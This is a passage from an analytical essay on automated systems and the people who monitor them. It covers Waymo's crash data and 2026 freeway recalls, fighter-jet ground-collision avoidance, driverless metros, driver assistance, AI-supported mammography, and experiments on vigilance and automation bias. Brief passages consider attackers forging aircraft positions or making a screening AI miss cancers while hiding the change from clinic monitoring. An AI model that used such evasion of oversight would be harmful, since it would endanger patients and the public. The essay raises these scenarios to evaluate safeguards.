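Empty cars also complicate the comparison, because in about half of driverless crashes there is nobody in the driverless car to be injured. Jang found that 66% of human crashes in a matched sample injured someone, against 28% of driverless crashes. The figure was 44% for driverless crashes with a passenger on board, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the apparent gap. These percentages measure how often a crash causes injury, not how often cars crash. Waymo points out that its airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside, and that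 crashes that set off an airbag have fallen by about as much as injury crashes. That seems a good answer, at least for the overall result.

Finally, the benchmark is an average that includes drunk and distracted drivers. A sober, attentive driver is a tougher standard and arguably the right one to hold a machine to. Waymo fairly responds that it wants to measure the effect on roads as they are, and that nobody can calculate a crash rate for sober drivers without knowing how many miles they drive. But to match Waymo, such drivers would need an injury-crash rate less than a fifth of the average driver's. Some careful drivers may manage that, but Waymo's advantage is large enough that it would probably remain under a considerably stricter benchmark.

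In a partial test using insurance data, the reinsurer Swiss Re worked with Waymo to compare Waymo's claims over 25.3 million miles with those of human drivers overall and of people driving newer cars with modern safety equipment. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Waymo had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers overall, and 86% and 90% fewer than drivers of the newer cars. Better equipment therefore explains little of the gap, though people driving new cars can be distracted too.

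We can't tell from a crash rate whether a good driver would have avoided a particular crash. In January 2026, an empty Waymo struck a nine-year-old crossing mid-block in a Santa Monica school zone, according to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary report by the NTSB, the US accident investigator. NHTSA has opened its own investigation.

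### Failures that cause no crash

Waymo's worst problem of 2026, cars driving into freeway construction zones, does not appear in its crash figures. In Phoenix, its cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones once on 11 April and five times on 19 April. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes the incidents to the cars giving too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failing to recognise the construction zone, or both. Waymo restricted freeway driving, recalled 3,871 vehicles, updated their software and began returning to freeways on 25 June.

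The problem came back in the autumn, when cars entered closed freeway lanes eight times between 1 October and 6 November and three more did so on 9 November, according to recall documents described in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that those last three came after a 6 November software update meant to reduce such events. However, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) dates an incident with three cars to 5 November, before the update. Around the same time, another car tried to get past highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic.

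On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety", according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026). The department noted that the new incidents had followed earlier restrictions and corrections. Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides everywhere. On 19 November it filed a recall of 4,488 vehicles, and at the end of the month it was still working on a permanent fix.

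Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the autumn closed-lane events. The events would not have changed the published rates, because those rates exclude freeways. For the same reason, the company's 95% figure, which it has cited in past disputes, does not bear directly on the freeway ban. Human drivers also enter closed lanes, but there is no benchmark for comparison because nobody seems to know how often they do so per million miles.

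Other recalls followed a similar course. Waymo can update every car at once, but this helps only if its engineers have understood the problem. In December 2025 it recalled cars that stopped for a school bus and then drove on while its lights were still flashing, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked, because most of the violations had happened after Waymo said the fix was in place, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

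Seven cars making the same mistake on one day is a mild example of common-cause failure. The intervals in the table, like Waymo's own, assume that crashes are independent. If one flaw can cause several serious crashes in a night, the interval should be wider than 85–99%, but three crashes are far too few to estimate how much wider.

### What the remote staff contribute

Waymo's crash record reflects the combined performance of its cars and the remote assistants who respond to their requests for help. In February 2026, about one assistant was on duty for every 43 cars. The same number of assistants would have meant about one for every 64 cars with the 4,488 vehicles in the November recall, though Waymo may well have hired more. Waymo says an outside audit found that the programme follows industry best practice. Without data on how often the cars send requests, nobody outside the company can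 estimate how many crashes the assistants prevent.

After the May incidents, Waymo expanded what assistants could do when a car entered a freeway construction zone. This should help with cars that recognise the zone, but not with cars that fail to recognise it, unless Waymo gives somebody another way to spot them.

### Other operators

IIHS says Waymo is the only US operator that voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage, so it is impossible to know how often the others' cars crash. The institute counted 50 police-reportable crashes for Cruise and 10 for Zoox, but had no mileage with which to calculate crash rates. Raw counts can be very misleading. For example, Tesla accounts for most of the federal crash reports on driver-assistance systems, but *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* attributes this largely to the size of its fleet.

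San Francisco is a useful exception, because operators there had to report some of their mileage to a state regulator. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) used those reports to compare driverless cars with human ride-hail drivers, whose work is closer to a taxi's than the average motorist's driving is. Waymo's cars crashed less often than the human drivers over about a million miles, while Cruise's crashed significantly more often over about three quarters of a million. The data are limited and old, but they are a reason not to assume that driverless cars in general are as safe as Waymo's.

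Jang's study compares types of crash, which does not require mileage, so it can include every company that files reports, but it is still mostly about Waymo. Under the strictest definition of driverless operation, 455 of the 456 crashes from 2021 to 2024 were Waymo's, partly because Cruise filled in the form differently. No published comparison of human drivers with Tesla's driverless taxis, or with Chinese fleets such as Baidu's Apollo Go, seems to give both the miles driven and a matched local benchmark.

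### What the record shows about attacks

The crash record provides almost no information about deliberate attacks. Waymo's safety data page does not discuss tampering, and the studies count crashes regardless of cause. If an attacker made a car injure someone, the crash would look like an ordinary software error unless an investigator found the real cause.

The reasoning used for deaths does not work for attacks, because it assumes that future miles will be like past ones, and an attacker could find a way in at any time. Even if it did work, and no attack had caused a crash so far, it would only suggest, with 95% confidence, that attacks cause fewer than one crash per 90 million miles. That would not be very reassuring, since Waymo drives that far in about five months.

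The recalls give some idea of how quickly Waymo notices an ordinary fault. Its safety committee first met about the Phoenix construction zones on 20 April, nine days after the first event and one day after the next five. It restricted freeway driving the day after seven cars entered closed lanes in May. Those mistakes were conspicuous because they happened in front of construction crews and other drivers. A hidden change would produce no such events for the committee to review until an attacker triggered it.

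## Comparisons in aviation, rail, driver assistance and medicine

Waymo's cars do all of the driving, but most machines in safety-critical work do only part of a job, and the results depend heavily on which part. A fighter pilot flies the aircraft with a computer that can take over if needed, whereas a driver using lane keeping must be ready to take over from the computer that steers.

### Aircraft that pull up by themselves

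The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes control of a fighter aircraft that is about to fly into the ground. The US Air Force introduced it on the F-16 in 2014. It is meant to prevent crashes in which the pilot of a working aircraft has passed out in a hard turn or lost track of which way is up.

The computer keeps predicting the path that the aircraft would follow if it rolled its wings level and pulled up at 5g, or five times the force of gravity. It compares this path with a stored map of the terrain by finding the smallest value, over the whole recovery, of

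h_path(t) − h_terrain(t) − h_buffer

Here h_path is the aircraft's predicted height at time t, h_terrain is the height of the ground below it, and h_buffer is a fixed safety margin. While the smallest value is above zero, there is still time to recover and the computer does nothing. When it reaches zero, further delay would take the aircraft below the safety margin during the recovery, so the computer rolls the aircraft level and pulls up. *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design* (2025) calls this a "last second" manoeuvre.

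*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes such systems as filters on the pilot's commands. Safe commands pass through unchanged, so the pilot gets control back once the aircraft is clear of the ground. The pilot can also interrupt a recovery or switch the system off, and it stays inactive if equipment it relies on fails.

*Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (Hobbs and Li, 2023) ranks the design priorities for a collision-avoidance system in fighter aircraft as "do no harm, do not interfere, prevent collisions". Preventing collisions comes last because fighter pilots sometimes fly low on purpose and will not tolerate a computer that keeps taking over the controls. One pilot told researchers that a single mistake by the system would probably lead pilots to turn it off. The computer therefore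 takes over only after the point at which a pilot would normally pull up.

Hobbs and Li credit Auto GCAS with saving 13 pilots in 12 F-16s, and Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* gives the same count. Most of these were probably real saves, because the computer acts so late that a pilot who was able to pull up would usually have done so already.

In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona blacked out in a turn at nearly 9g, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The student's instructor, flying nearby, saw the dive and radioed orders to recover at 12,500, 11,000 and 9,000 feet. At about the third call, the automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS) took over and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Pilots who black out this way are incapacitated for about 28 seconds, according to *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision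 Avoidance System Design*, so the student would almost certainly have hit the ground before regaining control. The instructor noticed the problem in time but could not control the student's aircraft.

In *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, the US Air Force Research Laboratory attributes 75% of F-16 deaths to flying a working aircraft into the ground and says the collision avoidance system can prevent 98% of those crashes. If both figures are right, the system could prevent nearly three quarters of F-16 deaths. This estimate comes from the laboratory behind the system, and confirming it would require counting both the crashes prevented and the similar crashes that still happened in aircraft with the system working.

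Auto GCAS can fail together with the instruments a pilot would use instead. In May 2023 an F-16 in South Korea partly lost electrical power 11 seconds after take-off. Within half a minute it had lost Auto GCAS, its main navigation system and the horizon lines on the pilot's forward display, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Report* (2024). No warning messages appeared, but the pilot recognised that the main display was wrong and briefly flew by sight through a gap in the clouds. Back in cloud, the pilot turned to the standby horizon display, which was also wrong. The pilot ejected at 710 feet, less than three minutes after take-off. This was a silent failure and a common-cause failure, and the view outside was the pilot's only remaining independent source of information.

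An F-16 without Auto GCAS crashed in Michigan in December 2020, killing its pilot, who had more than 1,000 hours in the type. The *United States Air Force Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* (2021) attributes the crash to the pilot's failure to recover from disorientation at night and in cloud. The aircraft had a simpler system that warns the pilot about the ground, but it relied on a radar in the belly, which pointed away from the ground during the steep, banked dive. Auto GCAS might have saved the pilot, but it needs navigation data, and the pilot had been trying to realign the navigation system after losing satellite signals.

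Because of the same dependence, an attacker who could forge the aircraft's position might make the system pull up over open country, or fail to pull up in front of a mountain. Hobbs and Li mention hardware and software checks on the system's requests to manoeuvre, but these may not help if the position is false.

On airliners, pilots carry out the collision-avoidance system's commands themselves, so they can follow a controller's contrary instruction instead, as one crew did before the 2002 collision over Überlingen.

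### Driverless metros

Lille opened a driverless metro line in 1983 and Vancouver followed in 1985. Paris converted its busy Line 1 to driverless trains by 2012. On these lines a computer controls when a train starts, how fast it goes and where it stops, but staff in a control room can halt the trains.

Serious accidents have been rare in these four decades. Two of the worst on automated urban lines happened in Japan. In 1993 a train in Osaka failed to stop at the end of the line and hit the buffers, injuring around 200 people. In 2019 a train in Yokohama left a terminus in the wrong direction and also hit the buffers, injuring more than a dozen. A broken wire kept the command to change direction from reaching the motors, and no automatic check stopped the train from leaving. An attentive driver would probably have braked as soon as it moved.

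It is much harder to say whether driverless metros are safer than metros with drivers. Both run on closed tracks, with no cyclists or oncoming traffic, and many lines with drivers already have equipment that stops a train if it passes a red signal. On those lines, removing the driver prevents only the driver errors that this equipment does not catch.

Platform doors complicate the comparison further. Most deaths on an ordinary metro involve people who fall, jump or climb onto the track, and a driver who sees them can rarely stop in time. Doors along the platform edge prevent most of these deaths, whether or not the train has a driver. Paris installed them on Line 1 as part of the conversion, so a fall in deaths there would not show that the computer drives better. The doors also create a small hazard. In 2022 a passenger on a driverless line in Shanghai died after getting caught between the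 platform doors and the train.

A fairer test would compare driverless lines with lines like London's Jubilee line, which has drivers on its trains and platform doors at some stations. Vancouver has the reverse arrangement, with driverless trains that have run for decades past platforms without doors. Collisions between trains are so rare on all these systems that even a good comparison would take many years to show a difference. The metros' history is strong evidence that computers can run trains safely on a sealed track, but only weak evidence that they do it better than drivers would there.

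### Cars that steer while the driver watches

Two kinds of driver assistance often come in the same car. Automatic emergency braking brakes only when a collision looks imminent. Partial automation (Level 2) works continuously while the driver supervises and can overrule it at any moment.

The evidence for emergency braking is good. IIHS's *Advanced driver assistance* reports that forward collision warning with automatic braking cuts rear-end crashes by half, while the warning alone cuts them by 27%. Braking systems that recognise pedestrians cut pedestrian crashes by 27%.

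IIHS (2024) found little evidence that partial automation brings any further benefit. Its sister organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute, compared insurance claims for 2017–19 Nissan Rogues with different equipment. Those with collision warning and automatic braking had 8% fewer claims for damage to other people's vehicles. Adding adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead, brought no further reduction, and neither did Nissan's partial automation, which also keeps the car in its lane. Among 2013–17 BMW and Mini vehicles, those with warning and braking had 13% fewer such claims, and those that also had adaptive cruise control had 25% fewer. BMW's partial automation brought no statistically significant further reduction.

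Insurance claims are an imprecise measure of partial automation's effect because they don't record whether the system was on or what kind of road the car was on. Drivers mostly use partial automation on fast roads, so thousands of claims for low-speed collisions could hide a real benefit. Jessica Cicchino of IIHS therefore looked at police-reported crashes of the same models in 17 states, including only the types of crash that partial automation might prevent.

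Compared with Nissan Rogues without crash-avoidance equipment, front-to-rear crash rates were 49% lower for Rogues with warning and braking, 54% lower for those that also had adaptive cruise control, and 62% lower for those with partial automation. Rogues with partial automation therefore had a crash rate about 17% lower than those with adaptive cruise control but no partial automation. But this difference was just as large on slow roads, where drivers have little reason to use partial automation and where, below 37 miles per hour, it keeps the lane only when following another vehicle. The system was probably off for much of the driving on those roads, so it is unlikely to explain the difference.

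Cicchino found that headlights were a likely explanation for the differences in crash rates. Rogues with partial automation more often had the better headlights, and the differences were largest in the dark. For the BMWs, partial automation had no significant effect on crashes in which a car left its lane.

Any benefit of partial automation in these vehicles was too small or too diluted to find with methods that easily detected the benefit of emergency braking. This could be because emergency braking steps in when the driver lapses, whereas partial automation relies on the driver to step in when it fails, after miles in which it has needed no help. The data do not prove that partial automation is useless, since Cicchino also could not tell whether it was on. The vehicles were between five and eleven years old in 2024, and newer systems may do better.

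### Breast screening in Sweden

In standard Swedish breast screening, two radiologists read every mammogram (a breast X-ray). Between April 2021 and December 2022, the MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to either this double reading or screening with AI support.

The AI scored each examination from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read examinations scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The AI therefore replaced the second reading for most women. It also helped the radiologists find suspicious areas. At least one radiologist read every examination, so the trial did not test whether AI can read mammograms alone.

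The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. That is 12% fewer, with a 95% interval from 35% fewer to 18% more. The upper end is just under the 20% increase that the researchers had decided beforehand to accept, so the trial showed that AI support was not much worse than double reading, but did not establish a reduction, despite AusDoc's headline.

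The trial gives firmer evidence that screening with AI found more cancers. Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening caught, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without. Specificity, the share of healthy women whom screening cleared, was 98.5% in both groups. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 29% more detected cancers and 44% less reading work for radiologists.

These results imply roughly 340 cancers found at screening with AI and 260 without, and about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. Screening with AI found nearly 80 more cancers, but only 11 fewer appeared between rounds. Some of the additional cancers would presumably have been found at the next screening, and finding them early may well help. Others may have grown so slowly that they would never have caused harm. Larger or more aggressive interval cancers were less common in the AI group, which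 is encouraging, but Gommers and colleagues report these counts only descriptively.

MASAI is strong evidence for a particular division of labour, but a different one might not work as well, since experiments have found that wrong AI advice can mislead radiologists. In another Swedish trial, ScreenTrustCAD, the AI acted as a third reader, and the two radiologists did not see its results. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that this triple reading did better than conventional reading. Triple reading does not reduce the number of readings radiologists do, but it keeps the AI's mistakes from influencing them.

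Tampering would be hard to spot from patients' outcomes. If an attacker made the AI give low scores to images that show cancer, the missed cancers might take up to two years to appear. A clinic could notice much sooner if the share of examinations scoring 10 suddenly fell, unless the attacker also raised healthy women's scores to keep that share constant.

### Are people and AI better together?

Many organisations keep a person involved because they expect a person and an AI system together to outperform either one alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) tested this by pooling the results of 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The tasks ranged from medical diagnosis to spotting fake hotel reviews.

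Hedges' g divides the gap between two average scores by the typical spread of individual scores. By this measure, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever did better (g = −0.23, 95% interval −0.39 to −0.07).

When people outperformed the AI, the combination did better than either alone (g = 0.46). When the AI was stronger, adding a person made the result worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). One team ran the same design on several tasks. On fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. On bird photographs, people scored 81%, the AI again 73% and the two together 90%. In over 95% of the systems in the meta-analysis, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's advice. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that only people who are good at a task know when to ignore that advice.

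The standard is demanding because picking the better performer after seeing the scores slightly favours whichever one got lucky, and an organisation may not know in advance which is better. But luck can't easily explain a gap as large as the one where the AI was stronger.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis on 420 mostly newer papers, all about generative AI, and found the same pattern. Combinations of people and AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of the two (g = −0.35), though only 171 of the 1,955 measurements allowed the second comparison. Combinations did better when people and AI handled separate parts of a task. The same team ran both analyses, and in this one AI agents did nearly all of the searching and data extraction, with small checks by the researchers. However, the studies hardly overlap with the earlier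 set, so the agreement is still informative.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) replied in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*. They re-examined the original 74 papers and found that the typical study gave people about 30 cases in one session, with no practice and no feedback on whether their answers were right. Few people could learn when to trust an AI under those conditions. In the ten studies that did give feedback, human and AI together did slightly better than the better of the two alone (g = 0.12). In the rest they did slightly worse (g = −0.17), but neither figure differed clearly from zero. The gap was wider where the AI explained its answers (g = 0.30 with feedback, −0.31 without). No study varied feedback experimentally, so other differences between the studies could explain the gap. The objection is reasonable, but it shows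 only that the problem may be fixable.

All of these averages come from AI systems working as intended. A person who slightly worsens ordinary decisions could still be worth having if the AI is sometimes compromised. In the hotel reviews, the person lowers accuracy by 4 percentage points. Suppose a compromised AI gets every review wrong, and the person notices, ignores it and scores the usual 55%. The person then improves overall accuracy only if the AI is compromised more than about 7% of the time. That is a very high rate of attack, and it is generous to assume the person would notice. The threshold would be far lower if errors during an attack did much more damage than ordinary ones, as they might at a water plant.

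### Where machines do better

Machines seem to do best with a narrow task, good sensors, quick feedback on mistakes and a safe state to fall back on. The systems above meet these conditions to different degrees.

| System | Task | Main sensors or data | Time until a mistake shows | Safe state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto GCAS | Avoid the ground | Navigation data, terrain map | Seconds | Wings level and climbing |
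| Driverless metro | Run trains on a closed track | Track and train equipment | Seconds to minutes | A stopped train |
| Emergency braking | Avoid hitting what is ahead | Cameras, radar | Seconds | A slower or stopped car |
| Partial automation | Keep lane and distance in varied traffic | Cameras, radar | Often never, if the driver corrects it | None without the driver |
| Mammography AI | Score an X-ray image | Standardised X-rays | Up to two years | Two radiologists |

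Five systems are too few to show which condition matters most. The mammography evidence suggests that a system can run without quick feedback if somebody has first measured its mistakes in a long trial. The lack of a safe state looks like the most serious weakness of partial automation, because the only fallback is a distracted driver. Waymo's cars can usually pull over, but stopping in a live freeway lane is itself dangerous.

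A safe state protects against faults better than against attackers, who can try to trigger it. Stopping every train on a metro line would mostly cause delay, but sudden braking on a crowded motorway could cause a collision.

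## Experiments on people who monitor automation

Bainbridge's claim that people cannot watch a quiet display for long rests on research that began in the Second World War. British airborne radar operators searching the Bay of Biscay missed more German submarines the longer they watched. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem, and he published his laboratory results in 1948. The experiments that followed covered machines that broke down or gave bad advice, but not machines that had been attacked.

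### Watching for a rare signal

Mackworth's participants watched a pointer move around a blank white dial, one step each second. They had to report when it skipped a step, which happened twelve times in 20 minutes, or about once in every hundred movements. Accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and then more slowly over the rest of a two-hour session, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter in a US National Academies book. A half-hour break after the first half hour restored performance completely, according to Shalev's *Mackworth’s clock is still ticking*.

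Psychologists call this fall the vigilance decrement, and it is usually modest. Teichner (1972), in *Predicting Human Performance III*, compared 37 studies that used simple visual signals and found a small loss, nearly all of it in about the first 35 minutes. Moving signals, such as Mackworth's pointer, produced larger losses, which Teichner attributed to tired eyes. Bainbridge's half-hour limit looks too strict for these tasks, because people got somewhat worse but kept detecting signals.

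The decline also depends on the display. The National Academies chapter describes experiments in which people monitored between 6 and 36 sources for several hours with little or no decline, although they missed signals throughout. A control room is more like those experiments than like Mackworth's dial. The decline may be greater in driving. In a 40-minute simulated drive in a partially automated car, people got worse at spotting hazards over time.

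Teichner thought the data were poor. Most studies gave participants too little practice, and few measured how many signals they could detect when fresh. Many also averaged results over 10 to 30 minutes, which hides the period when performance falls fastest.

In the detection model, if the chance of noticing a problem on each look falls by 10%, the mean detection time rises by only 11%. If someone looks a tenth as often, the mean detection time is ten times as long. So the vigilance decrement probably matters less than whether people look at all.

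Klein and Feltmate (2025) explain in *The vigilance decrement* that researchers still disagree about what causes the decrement. Signal detection theory can explain it as poorer perception or greater caution about reporting a signal, but people may also stop paying attention for a while because they look away or daydream. In *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025) report that the most recent studies consistently find greater caution and more lapses of attention, but do not consistently find worse perception. If that is right, breaks or reminders that signals do occur would help more than sharper displays.

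### Monitoring a machine while doing other work

Mackworth's participants mostly had one thing to watch. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had people monitor a machine while doing other work. Over four half-hour sessions on a simple flight simulator, participants steered by hand, managed the fuel and monitored an automatic routine that looked for system malfunctions. When the routine missed a malfunction, the participant had to catch it.

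The two experiments had 40 participants in total. For some, the automated routine caught a constant share of malfunctions, either 87.5% or about 56%. For others, it switched between the two rates every 10 minutes. Participants with the constant routine detected about 33% of the malfunctions it missed, compared with about 82% for those with the varying routine. This difference appeared after about 20 minutes. When monitoring was their only task, people detected the missed malfunctions very well, whether or not the routine's reliability varied.

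So the participants could do the monitoring, but they neglected it when they also had to steer and manage fuel and the routine's steady behaviour gave them no reason to keep reassessing it. Few people sit through a quiet shift without finding something else to do, which means that even an operator alone at night may not resemble the participants who only had to monitor.

One good objection is that even the more reliable routine missed one malfunction in eight, which no airline would accept. Another is that some of the operators' misses may reflect a sensible division of attention between three tasks rather than complacency.

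This experiment compared steady machines with changeable ones, so it does not directly show what happens when failures are rare, but other work does. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers look for tools in simulated luggage X-rays. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the bags contained one, and 30% when one bag in a hundred did. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) found that much of this effect disappeared when people could correct a hasty answer, so some of the misses were mistaken key presses.

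According to the National Academies chapter, people who train with frequent signals later detect more of them, even when signals have become rare. Operators of a machine that rarely fails get little such practice, so making a machine more reliable can make its operators worse at monitoring it.

### Looking without seeing

Complacency and automation bias can lead to the same mistake, whether the operator never checks the machine's diagnosis or checks it and accepts it anyway. In their 2010 review *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey argued that the two overlap and that both are largely problems of attention. They found both in experts and beginners. Simple practice did not cure complacency, and training or instructions did not prevent automation bias.

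In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) separated the two with a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. Software kept the oxygen, pressure and temperature within limits. When a part failed, an alarm came on, and the participant had to identify the fault and order the right repair. Each reading stayed hidden until the participant clicked on it, so the computer recorded which readings each participant checked. The researchers had worked out beforehand which readings each diagnosis required, which gave them a fair standard for how much checking was enough.

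Their first experiment had 56 engineering students in four groups of 14. One group diagnosed every fault unaided. The other three had an aid that named the fault. For one of these groups, the aid did only that. For another, it also listed what to do, and for the third, it carried out the whole procedure once the participant agreed. The researchers told all three groups that the aid was not perfect and that they should check its diagnoses. During the experiment, the aid gave 18 correct diagnoses in a row before giving a wrong one.

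Eighteen of the 42 people with an aid accepted the wrong diagnosis. In the unaided group, 13 of 14 identified the same fault correctly.

Only 7 of those 18 had skipped a reading they needed. The other 11 had opened all the readings they needed, and the readings plainly contradicted the aid. People who caught the error slowed down when the readings didn't fit, but those who missed it spent no longer on each reading than when the aid was right.

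To find out whether such people had taken in the readings, Manzey and colleagues ran a second experiment with 88 students, all using the most automated aid. The researchers stopped the simulation as soon as each participant had accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis, and asked what the readings had shown. Eleven people accepted the diagnosis, six of them without checking everything. Four others checked everything but could not correctly report what they had seen, and three of these remembered a nitrogen flow as normal when it was much too low. Only one knew that the readings contradicted the aid and followed it anyway.

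Knowingly siding with the machine was therefore the rarest of these mistakes. This is a problem for any organisation that relies on a person to check a machine's decisions, because 11 of the 18 in the first experiment would have passed an audit of which screens they opened. Manzey and colleagues cite a simulator study in which pilots made similar mistakes. They looked at the indicator showing what their autopilot was doing and still got it wrong.

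The aid was still useful overall. People who used it diagnosed nearly 100% of ordinary faults correctly, compared with 91% for the unaided group. If 43% of users accept a wrong diagnosis, the aid could be wrong about one time in five before its users made more mistakes than people working alone. In the experiment it was wrong one time in 19. This comparison assumes that all mistakes are equally serious, which would not be true if someone chose which wrong diagnoses the aid gave in order to do the most damage.

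The size of the effect is much less certain than its existence. In the second experiment, only 20% of the people who encountered their first wrong diagnosis accepted it. Two earlier studies with a similar task found rates of 21% and 75%. All of these participants were new to the job, unlike a control-room crew.

### More automation, harder recovery

Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014) pooled 18 experiments in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*. They found that as automation increases, routine work improves but recovery from failures gets worse, a pattern now called the lumberjack effect. Recovery was most likely to suffer when the machine chose what to do rather than only interpreting information.

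The capsule experiment fits this only in part. At the end, all the aided groups went back to working by hand. Those who had still made the repairs themselves kept the oxygen within limits better than at the start, while those whose aid had made the repairs did slightly worse. Nobody had become worse at diagnosis. People seem to have missed practice only in the part of the job that the machine had done for them.

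People were not clearly more or less likely to accept a wrong diagnosis when the aid automated more of the task. With the least automated aid, 43% accepted it, compared with 50% with the middle one and 36% with the most automated, but with 14 people in each group, these differences could easily be due to chance. Limiting a machine to advice may preserve manual skill, but it doesn't seem to make people less likely to accept bad advice.

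Manzey and colleagues, however, describe a flight-simulator study of pilots dealing with ice building up on an aircraft. One aid showed pilots where the ice was, and another also recommended how to respond. Both helped when they were right. When they were wrong, pilots did worse than with no aid, even though they could feel from the way the aircraft handled that something didn't fit. The harm was greater with the aid that recommended a response.

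In Jamieson and Skraaning's study, nuclear crews coped with failures equally well at every level of automation. The two researchers doubt that results from simpler systems can predict performance in complex plants. They think complex systems differ from simple ones in kind, so an operator's behaviour has to be studied where it happens. This view seems too pessimistic about the direction of the effect, which has appeared in many different tasks, but it is a good reason not to apply a percentage from a student experiment to a power station.

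### Radiologists given wrong advice

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale for how suspicious an image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI. The first 10 suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the AI was right | Correct ratings when the AI was wrong |
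|---|---|---|
| Little | 80% | 20% |
| Moderate | 81% | 25% |
| Extensive | 82% | 46% |

Experience made almost no difference when the AI was right. When it was wrong, the most experienced radiologists gave the correct rating about twice as often as the others, but still less than half the time.

The 46% is a rough figure because only five of the radiologists were in the most experienced group. Neighbouring points on the rating scale can lead to similar care, so a wrong rating does not necessarily mean a missed cancer. The AI was wrong in 12 of 40 cases, which would make it a poor product, although such frequent errors ought to have made the readers more suspicious.

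Dratsch told RSNA (2023), the radiologists' professional society, that the team planned to use eye-tracking to understand how radiologists reach decisions with AI. A later mammography study recorded where readers looked. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the typical reader's sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly indicated that there was no cancer. Readers were less likely to look at the cancer, and looked at it more briefly when they did. The AI may have missed cancers that people also find difficult, which could explain some of the fall but would not obviously explain why readers spent less time looking at them.

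These results are compatible with the Swedish screening trial, in which AI support helped radiologists find more cancers. Relying on a good AI improves a radiologist's readings in the many cases the AI gets right, even though it worsens them in the few it gets wrong.

### Loss of skill

Relying on a machine might also make people perform worse without it. The best-known recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Four Polish centres introduced an AI that highlights possible growths on the screen, but used it in only some procedures. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,443 procedures done without the AI, comparing those from the three months before it was introduced with those from the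 three months after.

The 19 doctors, all experienced, found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before the AI was introduced and in 22.4% afterwards, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5).

Nobody assigned patients at random, however, and the doctors may have been more rushed in the later period, when the centres did 1,382 colonoscopies, counting those with the AI, compared with 795 in the earlier one. Even with the AI, the doctors found adenomas in only about 25% of patients, which is lower than the rate without it a few months earlier. That suggests the patients or the working conditions had changed. The study is a good reason to run a proper trial, but weak evidence that three months with an AI made experienced doctors less skilled.

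### What keeps people watching

Telling people to pay attention does little. Mackworth warned some participants that an aircraft on a second display was about to enter a danger zone and that they should expect more signals, but their performance did not improve. In the capsule experiments, all participants had heard that the aid could be wrong.

Shorter watches work, at least for simple displays. Noyes lists Mackworth's remedies as shorter working periods, breaks, feedback on performance and, in the short term, amphetamines. Klein and Feltmate describe an experiment with a task like Mackworth's in which a 30-second interruption every five minutes greatly reduced the decline in performance. A plant that needs continuous monitoring would have to pay a second person to take over during breaks.

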